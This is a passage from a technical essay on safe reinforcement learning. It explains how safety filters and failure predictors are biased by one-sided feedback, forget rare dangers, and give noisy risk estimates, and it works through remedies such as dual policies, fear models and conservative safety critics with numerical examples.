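A reward penalty can keep the robot out of a flagged state as completely as a filter, as in the two-lane example. If the penalty only makes visits rarer, the robot corrects false alarms slowly. Suppose many regions each have a true risk of 2%, and the robot first visits each one ten times. It then returns 100 times to each region where it didn't fall, but only ten times to each region where it fell at least once. Its final risk estimates average 1.8% for the first group and 6.5% for the second. The overall average is 2.7% rather than 2%, although the robot recorded every visit correctly.

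Denrell (2020) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such averages are too pessimistic whenever better early results lead to more sampling. Bayesian learners, who take the sample size into account, are not biased on average. But when the true values and the observations are normally distributed, most of them still end with an estimate below the average true value.

Delayed feedback and lost records make missed hazards harder to correct. Suppose a bump on the ledge cracks an axle, which breaks three runs later and causes a fall. The run with the bump counts as clean, and a rule that labels the last five steps before a fall as dangerous labels the wrong steps. The predictor still misses the hazard on the ledge and may raise a false alarm elsewhere. If a fall destroys the robot's memory and the designers lose the record, the surviving data make the hazard look safer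 than it is. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents that receive a warning immediately after each dangerous step, but acknowledges that real feedback is often delayed, sparse and imperfect.

False alarms are easier to correct if a monitor flags a run without stopping it, because people can review the run afterwards. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks such alarms so that reviewers first see the ones most likely to be false.

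### Ten trials per region

Suppose the designers set a risk limit of 5%, and the robot visits each region of a platform ten times. The filter then closes every region where more than 5% of visits ended in a fall. One fall in ten visits is 10%, so a single fall is enough to close a region.

$$\text{true risk 2\%:}\quad P(\text{at least one fall}) = 1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$$

$$\text{true risk 20\%:}\quad P(\text{no fall}) = 0.80^{10} = 10.7\%$$

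The first region is well within the limit, yet the filter has an 18.3% chance of closing it permanently. The second region's fall rate is four times the limit, and the filter has a 10.7% chance of leaving it open. If it does, the robot keeps visiting, and its next fall comes after five more visits on average. There is an 87% chance that the fall comes within nine visits, which is soon enough to push the observed rate above 5% and close the region. The filter therefore usually corrects a wrong acceptance after one fall, but it never corrects a wrong rejection.

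More data can make wrong rejections more common. If the filter recalculates the rate after every visit, a fall on any of visits 11 to 19 will also close the 2% region. The chance that the region stays open forever is $(1 - 0.02/0.05)/0.98$, or 61%, by a standard result for random walks. The filter eventually closes the other 39% of such regions, because it can close a region at any time but never gets new evidence that would reopen one.

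### What a clean record proves

A region with true risk $p$ produces no failures in $n$ independent visits with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly 3. For ten visits the approximation gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so ten clean visits are compatible with a true risk of 20%. The bound falls below 5% only after 59 clean visits. A filter that required 59 would accept a region with a 20% risk only about twice in a million cases, but it would also reject 70% of regions with a 2% risk.

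The bound applies only to visits of the same kind under the same policy. A thousand steps from ten runs are not a thousand independent visits, because one steady run produces many clean steps. Slow visits to a region are also weak evidence that a robot can drive through it safely at twice the speed.

Treating a clean record as evidence about new states produces overconfidence. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 clean runs, 990 to the interior of the platform and ten to the ledge. The upper bound on the risk of a fall is 0.3% for this mix of runs, but 26% for the ledge alone. Now suppose the true risk at the ledge is 20% and the robot learns to drive there every time. A designer who relied on the overall bound would expect at most three falls in the next 1,000 runs, but there would be about 200. For a place the robot has never visited, $n$ is 0 and the record sets no limit on the risk.

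The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the 95% guarantee holds only for a region chosen in advance. If the robot visits 100 regions ten times each, and every region has a 30% risk, about three will have clean records, and the 26% bound will be too low for all three.

### Trying rejected cases on purpose

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gives the basic theory of one-sided feedback. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. It finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting a bad apple corresponds to a missed hazard, and discarding a good one corresponds to a false alarm.

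The remedy is to taste some apples that the learner expects to be bad. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the resulting guarantee. Take a learner that always sees the answer and makes at most $M_{\text{hazard}}$ mistakes of the first kind and $M_{\text{alarm}}$ of the second. A randomised version of it that sees only the apples it tastes will make, over $T$ apples, an expected number of mistakes of at most

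$$M_{\text{hazard}} + 2\sqrt{T\,M_{\text{alarm}}}$$

With five mistakes of each kind and 10,000 apples, the limit rises from 10 to about 452, entirely because of the false-alarm term.

The difficulty of the problem depends on whether good or bad apples are rare. If exactly one variety is bad, the learner can taste everything until it finds that variety, making only one mistake. If exactly one variety out of infinitely many is good, nearly every taste of a new variety is a mistake, but a learner that never tastes won't find the good one. Raman and colleagues show that the number of unavoidable mistakes in this second case grows with $\sqrt{T}$. An agent that has to find a few hazards in a mostly safe world is closer to the first case, and an agent looking for one safe route through dangerous terrain is closer to the second.

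The learner doesn't have to choose its tastings at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, a deterministic learner can find it whenever a randomised one can.

An agent likewise needs some information about the cases it rejects, but trying them can do much more harm than tasting an apple. The theory counts tasting a bad apple and throwing away a good one as one mistake each. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an apple-tasting algorithm to decide when to consult an expert, so an unnecessary taste means one extra question. On the ledge, an unnecessary taste could destroy a robot.

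Apples also keep arriving whatever the learner did with the last one, whereas a robot's action determines which state it reaches next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation by letting the learner choose the next apple from a given collection. A robot has less freedom because it can choose only among states it can reach from its current one.

### Comparing with a more lenient decision-maker

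One-sided feedback also distorts evaluation. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

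The 2017 paper's solution, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 70. Evaluators take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and treat as detained the 20 that the model rates riskiest. They know the outcomes of the remaining 70 and can compare them with the outcomes of the 70 the strict judge released. The comparison is fair if cases are assigned to judges at random, the condition that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses in detail.

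The warning about biased test data applies fully to a safety filter, but the solution mostly doesn't, because a single filter has no more lenient filter to be compared with. An earlier, looser version could serve as the comparison, but the agent has usually changed since then and now meets different states. A filter is easier to study than a judge in that designers can log everything it used, whereas judges may notice things that never enter the file. But if the filter blocks every case above a fixed threshold, even a complete log contains no outcomes for those cases.

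Retraining on accepted cases alone can also make a false alarm worse. In an example adapted from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), every state is safe, but 90% are type A and 10% are type B. The predictor has one adjustable number between 0 and 5. Raising it makes type B look safer and type A look more dangerous by the same amount. If the predictor were trained on the outcomes of all states, the best setting would be 0. At any higher setting, the filter accepts only type B states. Those are all safe, so retraining on them raises the number to its maximum of 5. The predictor then wrongly gives type A a 99.3% risk of failure.

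The example works even if the agent keeps meeting the same states, because a filter hides some of the outcomes. It does depend on a very crude predictor that cannot classify both types as safe. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming their outcomes are the worst within a plausible range. In a lending simulation, the results were close to those from retraining with every outcome visible. To apply this to an agent, someone would have to supply that range for states the agent has never entered.

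### When records attract visits

Police find crimes where they patrol, so when a system sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, the crimes they find there can lead it to send more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Each day an officer visits the area that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

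If the areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. In a simulation based on drug-crime data from Oakland, the model always sent patrols to the one of two areas with more crime, although patrols in proportion to crime would have spent only 56.7% of their time there.

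Residents report crimes regardless of where police patrol, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. If these reports get equal weight in the Oakland example, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier area a share of about 60%. To correct the effect, they discard records in proportion to visits. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there.

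A recorded crime attracts the next patrol, but with a safety filter a recorded fall keeps the robot away, so falls don't produce the same runaway effect. Clean visits could produce one if the predictor judged safety by counting them, because the lane the robot used most would look safest and the robot would use it even more. Dividing falls by visits avoids this, as long as the robot visits both lanes. Neither that nor the policing correction can help with a region the filter has closed, since there are no records to reweight. Much as in the equal-rates result, early chance results can decide which of two equally safe regions the robot keeps using.

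### Which actions the agent has to try

Not every false alarm matters. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) examines what a filter must get right if it replaces each proposed action with the nearest one it allows. Suppose the robot proposes a 30-degree turn towards the drop, but only turns of up to 10 degrees are safe. The best replacement is a 10-degree turn, which is 20 degrees from the proposal. The filter must allow that turn and block every unsafe turn that is at least as close to the proposal. These unsafe turns, which are those above 10 and up to 50 degrees, form the *critical set*. Wrongly blocking a 5-degree turn or wrongly allowing a 60-degree one makes no difference, because the 10-degree turn is closer to the proposal than either.

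Massiani and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient. They also argue that the agent needs no special exploration to block the critical set. If the filter wrongly allows actions in that set, the agent will keep choosing such actions until it learns not to. This is efficient, but it means that the agent discovers missed hazards by encountering them.

They tested the idea on a simple simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. The filter started out cautious and allowed more actions as the agent learned. Over 20 episodes and 196 steps, the craft failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final filter left out 43% of the safe state-action pairs, yet the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average. When the proposed actions were random, every safe action mattered, and the filter learned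 all but 9% of the safe set from 197 steps. The craft did not have to try every blocked action to correct a false alarm, because the filter's model generalised from each tested action to similar ones.

Both tests used a fixed proposing policy. Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set changes when the policy does. A harmless error can therefore become harmful as the agent learns. The false alarm at 5 degrees and the missed hazard at 60 degrees would each begin to matter if the ledge robot later proposed that turn.

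### A more accurate prior and more failures

Correcting a false alarm can lead to more failures. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. Each move had a 4% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The agent could see unsafe squares up to two steps away. It started with a prior belief about slipping, updated it after every move, and used it to estimate its risk over the next two steps. It avoided actions whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, unless every action did.

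The accurate prior had the correct slipping probabilities and high confidence in them. The vaguer prior overestimated slipping. The table gives averages over ten agents with 500 attempts each. The agent could move in four directions or stay put in the first version, and could also move diagonally in the second.

| Prior and risk limit | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 9 actions | Crossings, 9 actions |
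|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer, 1% | 0.5 | 384.6 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Accurate, 1% | 14.4 | 407.4 | 15.4 | 391.7 |
| Accurate, 0.33% | 1.1 | 421.3 | 2.2 | 430.0 |

With five actions and a 1% limit, the accurate prior led to almost 30 times as many failures as the vaguer one. An agent that tries to move away from an adjacent unsafe square has a 1% chance of slipping into it. The accurate prior estimated this chance correctly, and it was within the limit, so the agent regularly passed beside unsafe squares. The vaguer prior overestimated the chance at 6.25%, which kept its agent one square further away.

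The accurate agent estimated its risk correctly, so it was not overconfident about safety. But the risk limit applied to each decision separately, and 50 moves with a 1% risk each give a 39% chance of failure. Tightening the limit removed most of the failures and increased crossings. With nine actions, the vaguer prior lost nearly all its safety advantage and the agent hardly ever crossed, so an inaccurate prior is not a reliable safety margin.

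A third prior contained no information about the effects of actions. With five actions and a 1% limit, agents with this prior failed in 28% of 1,500 attempts, compared with 11% of 500 attempts when the limit was 33%. The strict limit led to more failures because every action near an unsafe square looked too risky, so the agent chose whichever seemed safest. In one run, the agent happened to stay put the first time it reached such a square. Nothing bad happened, so staying put seemed the safest choice there, and the agent repeated it on every visit until it slipped off the square. It never tried the other actions, so it had no evidence that any of them was safer.

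## How avoiding failures removes the examples the predictor needs

When an agent's predictor misses a hazard, the agent discovers it by failing. Once the agent has learned to avoid the hazard, it stops failing there. Suppose the ledge robot retrains its predictor on its last 100,000 steps. While the robot falls about once every 200 steps, those records contain about 500 falls. Once it falls only every 20,000 steps, they contain about five, so the predictor has a hundredth as many examples of a fall to learn from.

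A neural network predictor can forget a danger as examples of it become rarer in its training data. Even if it forgets nothing, its estimates of a rare failure are noisier than its estimates of a common one.

### How a network forgets a danger

A neural network computes every prediction from the same weights, so training on one state also changes its predictions for others. If the robot stops visiting an icy patch, the network's risk estimate for that patch can change as it trains on other states. A program that kept a separate risk estimate for every state would leave the patch's estimate as it was after the last visit.

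Suppose a very simple predictor computes the log-odds of danger as $b + wx$, where $x$ is the robot's position across the ledge, from 0 at the wall to 1 at the drop. After some falls it has learned $b = -6$ and $w = 8$, which gives a risk of 12% in the middle and 88% at the drop. The robot now drives along the middle and never falls, so every new record is a safe one at $x = 0.5$. Each training step on these records lowers $b$, and lowers $w$ by half as much. When the predicted risk in the middle reaches 1%, the predicted risk at the drop has fallen to 25%. When the risk in the middle reaches 0.1%, the risk at the drop is down to 2%, even though the robot has collected no new data there. A larger network could keep the two predictions further apart, but the new records wouldn't train it to do so.

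Keeping old records delays the forgetting. Many agents train on random batches from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience in which new records replace the oldest once it is full. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. An algorithm with a buffer of a million steps kept its skill at the first layout until about step 1.25 million, when a quarter of the buffer still came from that layout. The skill then faded as that share shrank. Another algorithm, PPO, which discards its records after each update, lost the skill soon after the first change of layout.

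The networks were large enough for all four layouts, since each algorithm did about as well when the layouts alternated at random as when it learned them separately. Nolle and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier layouts, but this reduced PPO's average forgetting of those layouts only from 0.90 to 0.76, where 1 means that a perfect skill was lost completely. However, the experiment measured whether the cars forgot how to park, not whether they forgot what was dangerous. The researchers also changed the layouts abruptly, whereas an agent that learns to avoid a danger changes its own data, usually more gradually.

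Behaviour can also change while the relevant examples are still in the buffer. Each training step unexpectedly changes a network's outputs for states outside the batch, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls *churn*. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of a deep Q-network on Atari games, a single update changed the action rated best in about 10% of all states. If an agent returns to an old mistake, the cause may therefore be a lack of examples or just churn from its latest updates.

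### The hill and the fear model

Lipton and colleagues designed their hill task, Adventure Seeker, to show an agent forgetting. A good policy is simply to go up when below a certain height and down when above it. The deep Q-network quickly learned roughly this policy, but then kept switching between it and always going up. The rate of falls settled at a level that further training did not reduce.

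They explain this as a cycle. While the agent still falls, its data contain falls, and it learns to keep away from the top edge. Its new data then contain almost no falls, only evidence that higher places give more reward. Training on these data teaches it to climb further, until it falls again. They found the same constant failure rate when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, where the standard agent typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times.

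Their fear model learns from two lists kept apart from the replay buffer, one of dangerous states and one of safe states, and draws half of every training batch from each list. The published algorithm never deletes anything from either. Suppose the agent falls once in 10,000 steps, and the last five states before each fall count as dangerous. An ordinary batch of 32 states would then contain a dangerous one less than 2% of the time, whereas the fear model sees 16 in every batch. (Ju and colleagues also keep separate stores for their safety critic.)

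The agent's own network can still forget that the edge is dangerous. But as the player nears it, the fear model's penalty lowers the value of going on, so the agent can relearn the danger before the player falls.

This worked completely on the hill. On the pole, it worked well in the good runs, which lasted millions of steps with only a few hundred failures. The warning horizon there was longer, at 20 steps, and early in training the pole fell sooner than that, so every state went on the danger list and the models diverged. The researchers dealt with this by phasing in the penalty over a million steps.

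The results were mixed on three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model earned more reward in all three games, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as agents without one. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a strategy that earned more reward by trading lives for points. Even if the predictor still predicts a danger, the agent will not avoid it if the penalty is too small.

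The pattern of falls fits the idea that forgetting caused them, but one result counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which the agent only lacked examples of catastrophe. The researchers also trained agents on extra copies of the catastrophic states, without a fear model, and this didn't help. They conclude that the agent needs a warning zone before the catastrophe, which is plausible because by the last state before a fall, it is usually too late for any action to help.

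*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a similarly disappointing result. Its agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and the researchers suspected that forgetting was the cause. They stored the starting position of every run that ended badly and began some later runs from those positions. The agent then moved more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Average reward is weak evidence about how often the agent crashed, since a cautious agent can crash less often without earning more reward.

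### Freezing an agent that plays Pong

Saunders and colleagues ran a more direct test. They had already used a classifier to block one Pong agent's forbidden moves, and they trained a second agent with a person blocking those moves only at the start. After that, the second agent could enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, but doing so brought a penalty larger than anything it could earn in a game. It learned to stay away most of the time, but its catastrophe rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

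To find out why, they counted how often the blocked agent still *tried* to enter the zone in the long run. They compared the agent while it was learning with the same agent with its learning rate set to zero, which freezes its weights. In each case, the agent either sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most likely one.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per game (standard error) |
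|---|---|---|
| On | Random draw | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Likeliest action | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | Random draw | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Likeliest action | 0 (0) |

The agent made fewer attempts only when it stopped learning, so randomness in its choice of actions was not the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets how bad the zone is and has to be reminded. They do not explain why the learning agent made more attempts when it always took its most likely action.

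The test shows that continued learning causes the attempts, but it doesn't show that missing examples do. Freezing the weights also stops churn, which can occur even with plenty of examples (although the 10% figure comes from a different family of algorithms). The result may also depend on when the researchers froze the agent, because a network frozen while that probability was 30% would presumably have kept making attempts.

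The agent forgot in both this experiment and the hill task. The Pong classifier could not forget, since nobody retrained it. A predictor retrained on the agent's latest data could in principle forget too, because it is also a network that sees fewer and fewer examples of danger, but neither experiment measured how much such a predictor forgets.

### The cost of labelling rare catastrophes

When a person has to supply the labels, rare failures are also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train their classifier as

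$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier has to learn from, and $\rho$ is the number of observations a person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the classifier learned from 120 catastrophes, and there were 166 observations to each one:

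$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The ratio was this low because the agent was new and kept trying to enter the zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks.

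A faster learner can therefore require more human time, because it stops producing catastrophes sooner. When dangers appear late in a task, the human time required is high from the start. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee an agent until it had reached all the ledges in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest, among other options, starting with an agent that explores aggressively and runs into many catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

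Labels that come from recorded falls cost no human attention, but the robot still has to run for $\rho$ steps to produce each example.

### Why estimates of rare failures are noisier

Suppose a predictor keeps all its data and estimates the failure rate by counting failures over 10,000 independent steps. If the true rate is 1%, it will count about 100 failures, and its estimate will typically be off by about 10% of the true rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it will count about ten failures and be off by about 32%, and at 0.01%, it will count about one and be off by about 100%. The absolute error shrinks, however, from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.01 percentage points. Whether the estimate gets better or worse as failures become rarer therefore depends on whether relative or absolute error matters.

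Training in small batches adds to the noise. If 0.1% of the stored steps are failures, 77% of batches of 256 steps contain none, and the rest contain at least 3.9 times the true share of failures. Most updates therefore lower the predicted risk, and a few raise it sharply. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) similarly argues that near misses and crashes carry most of the useful information about the safety of self-driving cars, but are so rare that training updates vary widely and can move the model in the wrong direction.

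### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this noise limits how safe an agent can become. A safer policy breaks the safety rule less often, which leaves fewer violations to estimate risk from. The risk estimate gets worse, and the policy then becomes less safe. They call this the *safety paradox*. Rare rewards are a milder problem, because an agent that finds a reward goes back for more and so collects the examples it lacks.

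Their analysis uses a discounted safety critic of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues train. For a state $x$ it estimates

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. Suppose the estimate $\hat F(x)$ is the average of $\gamma^N$ over $K$ separate runs from $x$. Then the expected relative error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\hat F(x) - F(x)}{F(x)}\right|\right] \;\le\; \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N(x)}{\sqrt K} \;+\; \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2(x)}{\gamma^{\mu_N(x)}}$$

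$\mu_N$ is the mean of $N$ and $\sigma_N^2$ is its variance. Both terms grow when the time to failure becomes less predictable. The last term also grows when failure comes later on average, because $\gamma^{\mu_N}$ gets smaller.

If the robot starts ten steps from the drop, and each move takes it one step closer with probability $p$ and one step away otherwise, its time to failure has mean $10/(2p-1)$ and variance $10 \cdot 4p(1-p)/(2p-1)^3$. (Yang and colleagues multiply the variance by the square of the distance in their version of this example, but the times taken to get each step closer are independent, so their variances add.) With $p = 0.9$, the mean is 12.5 steps and the variance about 7. With $p = 0.6$, the mean is 50 and the variance 1,200. The reckless robot nearly always falls within a few steps of the average time, while the more careful one may last 20 steps or 120.

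For $\gamma = 0.97$, the discount in their experiments, and 100 runs, the bound on the relative error rises from 1.8% to 521%.

A further theorem extends this beyond the simple walk. A policy counts as safer than another if it is less likely, in every state considered, to move closer to a violation. By the theorem, the safer policy's time to failure has at least as large a variance. This is because a safer step more often leaves the agent further from the drop, where more can still happen before it falls, and because the outcome of the step itself becomes less certain as $p$ decreases towards one half.

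### How far the argument reaches

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, which can grow much faster than the error itself. For the walk, we can calculate the error exactly. The table again uses 100 runs and $\gamma = 0.97$, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Chance of stepping towards the drop | True score $F$ | Bound on relative error | Typical relative error | Typical absolute error |
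|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.685 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.304 | 521% | 6.1% | 0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | none | 88% | 0.005 |

The error grows by a factor of eight between the first two rows, so the effect exists, but the bound grows by a factor of about 300. Even with unlimited runs, when the actual error would vanish, the bound would still be 511%, because its last term doesn't depend on $K$.

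The theorems don't apply to the last row. The robot there steps away from the drop more often than towards it and has only a 1.7% chance of ever falling, so its average time to failure is infinite, and both theorems require a finite average. They therefore cover only states from which the policy is certain to fail eventually, and a well-trained agent should spend little time in such states. The relative error in the last row is enormous, but it would hardly affect a filter with a limit of 0.05, because an estimate of 0.005 that is off by 0.005 is still far below the limit. From a state where the policy never fails, every run scores zero, so the estimate is exact.

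The theorem about variance also assumes a continuous measure of distance to a violation, which a single step can change only by a limited amount. In states far from a violation, the time the agent spends on the first stretch must be only weakly related to the time it spends on the rest. Each policy must also be at least as likely to move closer to the violation as not. One step of the proof looks doubtful. It changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the time to failure from all other states stays the same, but a robot further back may have to pass through the changed state to reach the drop. The conclusion still holds in the simple walk.

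The theorems also don't establish the last step of the paradox, that a noisy estimate makes the policy less safe. Noise of this kind is as likely to make a state look too dangerous as too safe. It becomes harmful because the agent tends to pick actions whose risk the critic happens to underestimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The strongest reason to worry about the shortage is that a filter has to judge even actions the current policy no longer takes, and a safe agent's new records contain no runs with those actions. The theorems leave this problem out because they concern only the risk of continuing with the current policy.

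### A second policy that looks for violations

When violations are too rare, an agent can deliberately collect more. Yang and colleagues train a second policy, the *dual* policy, only to break the safety rule soon. Once the critic classifies more than 95% of recent cases as safe, the dual policy starts collecting half of the new data. The total amount of data stays the same, so the comparison with other methods is fair. In pictures of two navigation tasks, the two policies take similar routes, but the main policy steers around the hazards and the dual policy goes straight through them.

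If the critic learned from these extra failures directly, the main policy would look far more dangerous than it is. The algorithm therefore gives each record an *importance weight*, which is the main policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the dual policy's probability of taking it. If the dual policy turns towards the drop with probability 0.4 and the main policy does so with probability 0.1, a record of that turn gets a weight of 0.25.

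The gain comes from averaging over more failures. If 10,000 steps contain ten falls, each counted fully, the estimated failure rate is typically off by about 32%. If the same number of steps contains 100 falls, each counted as a tenth of a fall, the estimate is the same on average but typically off by only 10%. Half-and-half batches like those of Lipton and colleagues also give a network more failures to learn from, but they inflate the predicted risk unless the examples are weighted.

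Because weights multiply along a run, ten turns like the one above reduce the weight to about one in a million, and the record then has practically no influence. The algorithm therefore limits how far the two policies can diverge. It also estimates each weight from the single run that led to the state, because adding up every possible route to that state would be impractical.

### Results on 14 simulated tasks

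Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight navigation tasks with hazards and six tasks in which a simulated walking, hopping or swimming robot must keep to a speed limit. Averaged over all 14 tasks, it had the fewest violations of the nine algorithms compared, and its return was practically tied for the highest. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy, where violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all tasks by the end of training. Adding the dual policy made them about ten times as common in most tasks.

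The table gives the average number of rule-breaking steps per episode over the last tenth of training, with the standard deviation across five repetitions.

| Task | Violations without dual policy | Violations with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Push an object | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
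| Hopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The improvement is clear in the goal task. In the pushing task, the difference is smaller than the spread between repetitions. The half-cheetah kept to its speed limit without any help, so avoiding failures does not always make a safe policy less safe.

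The researchers also measured the critic's errors in four navigation tasks, on 100,000 states gathered after training. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and were much more spread out without it. This is the best evidence in this literature that a shortage of violations makes a predictor worse, because the test measures the predictor's own errors and not just the agent's behaviour.

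The reason the errors shrank is less clear. The buffer held two million samples and training lasted two million steps, so the algorithm never had to discard an early violation. If violations made up 1% of a full buffer, it would still contain 20,000 of them. But they had become a small part of the data, and many came from older, less skilled policies. Adding new violations reduces noise, keeps the network from forgetting old dangers, and provides examples of hazards close to the agent's current route. All three would improve the critic, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

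More violations do not always help. In tests on eight tasks, activating the dual policy when only half the cases looked safe produced about seven times as many violations as the standard setting, though still very few. Allowing the two policies to differ twice as much raised violations twentyfold. Most of the increase in both tests came from one task, in which a car pushes an object. The researchers attribute the increases to the growing difference between the data and the main policy's behaviour.

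### Learning more without more failures

Yang and colleagues intend their method for simulators, where a violation does no damage and only the finished policy has to be safe. With real robots, a dual policy would deliberately drive them off ledges. Replaying old failures more often is safe, but it can't supply an example of a danger the agent has only just become able to reach.

Another approach is to get more information from each violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also observes that safety feedback becomes sparse as violations become rare. Its critic learns from a graded signal, $1 - e^{-\varpi H}$, where $H$ measures how badly a state breaks the rules and $\varpi$ sets the sensitivity. With $\varpi = 2$, a violation of 0.1 gives a signal of 0.18 and a violation of 1 gives 0.86, so the critic can distinguish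 a slight breach of a speed limit from a serious one. When $\varpi$ is very large, every violation counts the same, and for a policy without randomness the critic becomes the one that Yang and colleagues analyse. But the signal is zero in every state that keeps to the rules, so it doesn't help an agent that has stopped violating them. The distance measurements that Dalal and colleagues used don't have this limitation.

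A learned simulator can supply the missing violations instead, as in the PROCO method of Xue and colleagues. The simulator's errors build up with every step, which matters most for states where failure is already unavoidable but still some steps away. This is a second reason for PROCO to label states more strictly than the real rule does. A robot skidding towards the drop reaches a boundary slightly inside the edge in fewer simulated steps, so the simulation can end before its errors grow too large.

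## Predictors that overestimate risk in unfamiliar states

When it is impractical to collect examples of a danger, designers can instead make the predictor predict more risk in states where it has little data. The agent then has less reason to enter states that would otherwise look safe only because of that lack of data.

The robot in the earlier example chose among ten routes, each with a true risk of 10%. It took the one unfamiliar route whenever the predictor underestimated that route's risk, which was half the time. If the designers add 5 percentage points to the predictor's estimate for that route, the robot takes it only 11% of the time. When it does, the adjusted estimate is too low by 1.9 percentage points on average, instead of 3.2.

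This caution can also keep the robot off the best route. If the unfamiliar route had a true risk of 6%, it would be the best choice, but the robot would take it 40% of the time with the extra 5 points, compared with 84% without them. When the robot avoids the route, it also collects no data that could correct the estimate.

### Training a critic to overestimate

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built the overestimate into the training objective of a safety critic. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates the reward of actions missing from a fixed dataset, and reversed its sign. Their critic $Q$ minimises

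$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the store of past experience and $\pi$ is the current policy. As is usual for a safety critic, the target $y$ combines the observed outcome with the discounted risk of the next state.

- The term with $a\sim\pi$ raises the predicted risk of the actions that the current policy would choose in recorded states.
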